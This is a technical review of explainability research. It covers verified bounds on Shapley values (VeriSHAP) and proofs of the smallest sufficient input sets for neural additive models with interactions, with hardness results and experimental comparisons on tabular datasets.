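Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and TreeMSR 100 times each on the Mushroom, Default and Auto networks, using as many samples as fit in GPU memory. TreeMSR, from Witter and colleagues, corrects the Shapley values of fitted trees by sampling, much as ProxySHAP does for interactions. Neither estimator was as accurate as VeriSHAP. The 100 runs of KernelSHAP took 346 seconds on Mushroom and 351 on Auto, longer than VeriSHAP took to find the exact values.

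The repetitions show how much the estimates vary, but 100 is probably more than needed. A single KernelSHAP run on Auto took about 3.5 seconds, a ninetieth of VeriSHAP's time. A program could also avoid the memory limit by processing the samples in smaller batches. Sampling is still the better choice for someone who needs a quick and roughly correct explanation.

Exact values are also useful for testing estimators. Earlier studies usually took their true values from models that are easy to explain. Musco and Witter used boosted trees, and *PolySHAP* used random forests for tabular data and enumeration of at most 16 inputs for images and text. With VeriSHAP's values for neural networks, Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. Witter and colleagues had reported that TreeMSR's errors were up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, but part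 of that success may have come from testing a tree-based estimator on tree models.

When exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute, bounds can still reveal bad estimates, because any estimate outside the interval must be wrong. Boetius and colleagues applied this idea to the Steel data and called an estimate's distance to the nearer bound an "optimistic" error. That description fits only estimates outside the interval, because an estimate inside it could be exactly right and still receive a positive error.

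### Correct scores for a chosen game

VeriSHAP's bounds hold for the chosen value function, which for the tables is an average over 100 particular background samples. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. PyRAT, a tool that Kaulen and colleagues describe, allows for rounding when it calculates its limits. Boetius and colleagues don't mention a similar safeguard. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so the lack of one matters mainly for a strict claim of proof.

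Proven Shapley values omit the same information about interactions as unproven ones. In the three-input example, the search for c's score found that c contributes 6 when a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, which reveals the three-way interaction. Adding up the branches reduces this to a single score of 2, which does not show the interaction.

The method could also bound interaction scores, though Boetius and colleagues leave this to future work. For the pair {a, b}, whose interaction is 3 without c and 9 with it, the first bounds on the Shapley interaction index would be [3, 9], and one split on c would give the exact score of 6. Proven bounds would be especially valuable for interactions, because Thies and colleagues describe earlier sampling estimators for them as either slow or inaccurate. But 60 inputs have 1,770 pairs to bound, and each pair's interaction combines four outputs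 instead of two, so loose limits on the outputs would widen the bounds more than they do for single inputs.

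## Any-Order Neural Additive Models: proving which inputs are enough to fix a prediction

VeriSHAP uses bound propagation to bound how much each input contributes to a prediction. Similar verification tools can prove that a few inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction. A bank could use such a proof to show that an applicant's income and debts determined its decision, and that no small change to the rest of the application would have altered it.

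Such a set of inputs is sufficient only for the range in which the other inputs are allowed to vary. This range is often given as a radius ε, meaning that each of the other inputs can move by at most ε. The set of all inputs is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets.

### Smallest sets and sets with no removable member

The usual greedy search starts with every input fixed and frees each one in turn if a verifier confirms that the remaining fixed inputs are still sufficient. This takes n queries for n inputs, and no input can be removed from the final set without making it insufficient.

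The result may still be larger than necessary. Suppose a model's score is 5 above the decision boundary, and freeing inputs p, q and r can lower it by up to 5, 3 and 2 respectively. A search that frees p first uses up the whole margin, so it must keep q and r fixed. Freeing q and r instead also uses up the margin, but leaves only p fixed. Neither {q, r} nor {p} stays sufficient if an input is removed, but {p} is the smallest sufficient set.

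Finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes a prediction is NP-hard even for decision trees, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). For ordinary networks, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions about whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of inputs of limited size, and the responses are all the values the other inputs can take. Unlike a proposed answer to an NP problem, even a single proposed set is hard to check, because it fails if any combination of values for the other inputs changes the prediction.

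*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is just as hard for continuous inputs and within a radius ε. Methods for ordinary networks therefore usually stop at a set from which no input can be removed, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does within a time budget.

### Why models without interactions are easier

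A basic neural additive model (NAM) has one small network per input and adds up their outputs, so the worst drops also add up, as in the example with p, q and r. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that freeing inputs in order of their worst drop, smallest first, leads to the smallest sufficient set. A sufficient set stays sufficient when a fixed input is replaced with one that has a larger drop. So if the k inputs with the largest drops are not sufficient, no other k inputs are.

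A verifier can only bound each drop, so the method narrows the bounds by bisection until they no longer overlap, then sorts the inputs. These queries are fast because each one involves a network with a single input. After sorting, the search needs at most one query on the whole model per input, or about log₂(n) queries for n inputs with binary search. Nearly equal drops take more rounds of bisection to separate, but the number of rounds is at most linear in the model's size in bits.

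Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that the problem takes polynomial time if every input has a fixed, short list of possible values. They left the effect of interactions open.

On a breast cancer dataset, Bassan and colleagues' method found sets averaging 4.0 inputs in 36 seconds, while greedy searches took more than ten minutes and returned about 16 inputs. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, their method took longer than greedy search but returned 5.6 inputs instead of at least 9.5. Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time on HELOC from 318 seconds to 7, but only 25% of the resulting sets passed a later check by the verifier.

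### Hardness returns with interactions

An Any-Order NAM has components that can take several inputs:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), summed over a chosen list of input sets T.

Here b is a constant, and f_T is a network that receives only the inputs in T. The model predicts class 1 if F(x) is at least zero. Its order is the size of the largest T, so F is the kind of additive model that an interaction index of the same order can recover. The design comes from *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022), where each input's network produces a vector and the model forms interactions by combining these vectors element by element.

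Interactions break the ranking method because the drop from freeing several inputs together is no longer the sum of their separate drops. Suppose a and b are both 1 and can each fall to 0 when freed. For max(a, b), freeing either input alone doesn't lower the output, but freeing both lowers it by 1. For the product ab, freeing either input lowers the output by 1, and freeing both also lowers it by 1.

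In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that no shortcut can replace the ranking in general, because for some constant k, finding the smallest sufficient set in models of order k is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for ordinary networks.

The proof starts from a problem about a logical formula. The formula is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of conditions such as "x₁ is true" or "x₃ is false". One term, t*, has a condition for every variable. The problem is to decide whether r or fewer of the conditions in t* are enough to make the whole formula true, whatever values the other variables take. This problem has the same structure as the search for a sufficient set, and earlier work had shown it to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

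Refaeli and colleagues turn the formula into a NAM by giving each term a component that outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise, and setting b to −1/2. The score is then positive exactly when the formula is true. The sample to be explained is the assignment that satisfies t*. A subset of the conditions in t* guarantees that the formula is true exactly when the matching inputs are sufficient for the prediction, so a fast way to find the smallest sufficient set would also solve the formula problem. If every term has at most d conditions, the model's order is at most d.

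The printed proof mistakenly applies the limit of d conditions to t* as well as to the other terms. Because t* includes every variable, the formula could then have only d variables, and a computer could try every case. The limit was presumably meant only for the other terms. If so, t* can't be a single component, but n single-input components can replace it. Each subtracts 1 from the score if its input differs from the sample, and every other term adds n when it is true. With b set to 0, the score is at least 0 when the formula is true and at most −1 when it is false.

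The theorem doesn't specify k, so it doesn't show that models with only pairwise interactions are hard to explain. The paper also concludes that the search needs exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case. This is slightly stronger than what Σ₂ᵖ-hardness implies under standard assumptions, which is that a polynomial number of queries isn't enough.

### Letting each component choose its own worst case

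One way around the theorem is to require a stronger property that is easier to check. A set is strongly sufficient if the prediction stays the same even when the free inputs can take different values in different components. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of three binary inputs and two components, f₁₂ and f₂₃, with b = 0. The sample is (1, 0, 1), and the candidate set is {1, 3}, so only x₂ is free.

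| Value of x₂ | f₁₂(1, x₂) | f₂₃(x₂, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sample) | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 for both values of x₂, so {1, 3} is sufficient. But if f₁₂ uses x₂ = 0 while f₂₃ uses x₂ = 1, the score is −4, so {1, 3} is not strongly sufficient. No real input could produce that score, because x₂ can't have two values at once. Strong sufficiency also covers every real input, where all components use the same value for each variable, so a strongly sufficient set is always sufficient.

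The test for strong sufficiency is a sum. Let Δ_T be the most that component T can move the score towards the other class when its free inputs vary. The set is strongly sufficient if and only if

Σ Δ_T ≤ |F(x)|, summed over all components.

In the example, f₁₂ is already at its minimum, so it can't lower the score, but f₂₃ can lower it by 5. The total possible drop of 5 exceeds the margin of 1.

Whether a set is strongly sufficient depends on how the model divides its score among components. If we subtract 5x₂ from f₁₂ and add it to f₂₃, the model still computes the same function. But now f₁₂ is −2 and f₂₃ is 3 for both values of x₂, so neither can lower the score, and {1, 3} is strongly sufficient. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have strongly sufficient sets of different sizes.

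To find the smallest strongly sufficient set, the verifier first bounds the drop Δ_T for each component and every choice of free inputs within it. A model of HELOC's 22 inputs with a component for every input and every pair has 715 such drops. The verifier then solves an integer program, an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, to find the fewest fixed inputs that keep the total drop within the margin.

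The method solves this program twice, once with the upper bounds on the drops and once with the lower bounds. If both solutions have the same size, the set found with the upper bounds is the smallest sufficient set. Otherwise the verifier narrows the bounds and the method solves both programs again. The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model, but each round needs many verifier queries and two integer programs, any of which can be slow. If the search stops early, the set from the upper bounds is still sufficient, though it may not be the smallest.

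### Merging components that share inputs

The second way around the theorem keeps the ordinary definition of sufficiency but restricts the model. Merging f₁₂ and f₂₃ into one component of x₁, x₂ and x₃ forces x₂ to take a single value, so the worst drop is 0 and {1, 3} passes the test. Refaeli and colleagues merge all components that are connected through shared inputs throughout the model. The merged groups share no inputs, so their worst cases can all occur together in one real input. Strong sufficiency is then the same as ordinary sufficiency, and the same search returns the smallest sufficient set.

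The groups have to be small, because a group of s inputs has 2^s − 1 drops to bound. This is stricter than requiring few interactions. A chain of 21 pairwise interactions would connect all 22 HELOC inputs into one group with about 4.2 million drops. The few dozen interactions that Zhang's team typically found among ten inputs would usually connect all ten.

Refaeli and colleagues tested whether small groups arise without being imposed. They trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets, detected the strongest interactions with a method by Enouen and Liu, and built additive models from those interactions. No group had more than four inputs, and the search succeeded on every test sample. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease. The resulting sets explain the additive models rather than the original networks.

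### Results on nine datasets

The main experiments use second-order models and a radius of 0.1, which for continuous inputs is a tenth of a standard deviation. Each model has a version that includes every pair of inputs and a sparse version. The experiments compare both new methods with two greedy searches, one that frees inputs in a fixed order and one that frees the least sensitive inputs first. The table gives the average set size as a percentage of all inputs. For the greedy searches, it shows only the better of the two averages.

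| Dataset (inputs) | All pairs: strong sufficiency | All pairs: greedy | Sparse: smallest set | Sparse: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike Sharing (12) | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| California Housing (8) | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS (13) | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes (8) | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
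| German Credit (20) | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| HELOC (22) | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

The sparse method had the smallest average on all nine datasets, as its theorem predicts. Strong sufficiency gave the smallest average on only four.

The largest advantages are partly due to greedy searches that ran out of time. On the all-pairs models, the fixed-order search finished for only 4 of German Credit's 200 test samples. On HELOC, that search and the strong-sufficiency method both finished on only 70 of 2,000. If the averages include unfinished searches, they overstate the size of the sets that greedy search would eventually find. On Adult, VeriX+, a faster search that frees inputs in blocks, found sets averaging 25.5% of the inputs on the 7,562 samples it finished, about the same as strong sufficiency.

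The speed gain is clearer. Strong sufficiency had a lower mean time than both greedy searches on eight datasets. On Adult, its mean was 63 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for the greedy searches, and its median was 18 seconds, compared with 332 for VeriX+. The sparse method was the fastest on seven datasets. The paper's text lists California Housing as the only exception, but a greedy search was also faster on Diabetes.

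On the two smallest datasets, strongly sufficient sets were larger on average than the smallest ordinary sufficient sets, found by exhaustive search. The averages were 0.82 and 0.62 inputs on Diabetes, and 1.57 and 1.26 on California Housing. With only eight inputs, exhaustive search took about as long as finding the strongly sufficient sets, but on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, it finished none of the 200 samples.

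A second exact method averaged 1.17 on California Housing. Both exact methods finished every sample, so their averages should have been equal. The verifier may be the cause, because most of the experiments used α-CROWN, which can fail to prove a true statement. If that happened, some of the sets reported as smallest may not be the smallest.

### What interactions add to accuracy and cost

Refaeli and colleagues also compared second-order models with single-input NAMs. The table gives their accuracy, the average number of inputs in an explanation and the average time to find one.

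| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Inputs in the set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Single inputs | 86.2% | 1.22 | 5.8 |
| | All pairs | 88.9% | 1.57 | 71.9 |
| | Sparse pairs | 87.8% | 1.26 | 49.8 |
| COMPAS | Single inputs | 66.5% | 3.69 | 3.9 |
| | All pairs | 67.4% | 6.58 | 26.4 |
| | Sparse pairs | 68.0% | 2.56 | 40.4 |
| Heart Disease | Single inputs | 85.2% | 2.85 | 1.1 |
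| | All pairs | 85.2% | 3.79 | 130.5 |
| | Sparse pairs | 85.2% | 2.46 | 182.6 |

Pairs also improved accuracy on Bike Sharing, the fourth dataset in the comparison. On Heart Disease they made explanations more than a hundred times slower without improving accuracy. The sparse models were at least as accurate as the all-pairs models on seven of the nine datasets, and at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate on the other two.

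Larger interactions soon became impractical. For sparse models of Bike Sharing, accuracy rose from 91.6% at order 2 to 91.8% at order 3 and 93.0% at order 4, with groups of up to four, five and six inputs, respectively. The average explanation time rose from 243 seconds at order 2 to 914 seconds at order 3. At order 4, only 32% of the samples had a usable explanation within the one-hour limit.

### How the allowed range shapes the answer

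A radius of 0.1 allows only small changes to the inputs, and many predictions stay the same even when every input is free to vary within it. For those predictions, the empty set is sufficient. On Breast Cancer, the smallest sets for the sparse model averaged 0.48 inputs, so at least half of them were empty. An empty set proves that the prediction is stable within the radius, but it doesn't identify any input as important.

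Wider ranges require larger sets. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous inputs in the Heart Disease dataset vary over their full range in the training data, the strongly sufficient sets grew from 29.1% of the inputs to 61.2%, or about eight of 13. A wide range can also include combinations of values that no patient would have, and a set may need extra inputs just to rule these out.

The range also seems to make categories more likely than measurements to appear in an explanation. For one patient, the model predicted no heart disease, and the search returned five inputs, all of them categories: chest-pain type, resting ECG result, exercise-induced angina, the slope of the ST segment (part of the ECG) and thalassemia status. A greedy search returned eight inputs. The model receives categories as whole numbers, and a change of 0.1 can't turn one category into another, so the experiment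 apparently let categories change freely while measurements such as maximum heart rate could barely move. The paper also states that no set of four or fewer inputs is sufficient for this patient, but the search proved this only for strong sufficiency.

### Interactions that a sufficient set leaves out

A sufficient set doesn't show how its inputs interact. In the earlier example of a network that computes a + 2b + 3ab + 6abc and approves applications, the smallest sufficient set is {a, b}. With the same threshold, {a, b} is also the smallest sufficient set for a network that computes 3a + 3b, which has no interactions.

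The set also leaves out c, although c takes part in the largest interaction, because the inputs in the set already fix the decision. There can be several smallest sets. If a network approves when either of two inputs is present, and both are present, each is sufficient alone. The search would return only one of them, and a user might wrongly conclude that the other has no effect.

Refaeli and colleagues show that the sparse method can also find the smallest set of inputs whose change could flip the prediction. In the network with three inputs, {a} and {b} are both such sets, while changing c alone can't flip the prediction. Strong sufficiency has no such counterpart, because components whose values vary independently may flip the prediction in a way that no real input can.
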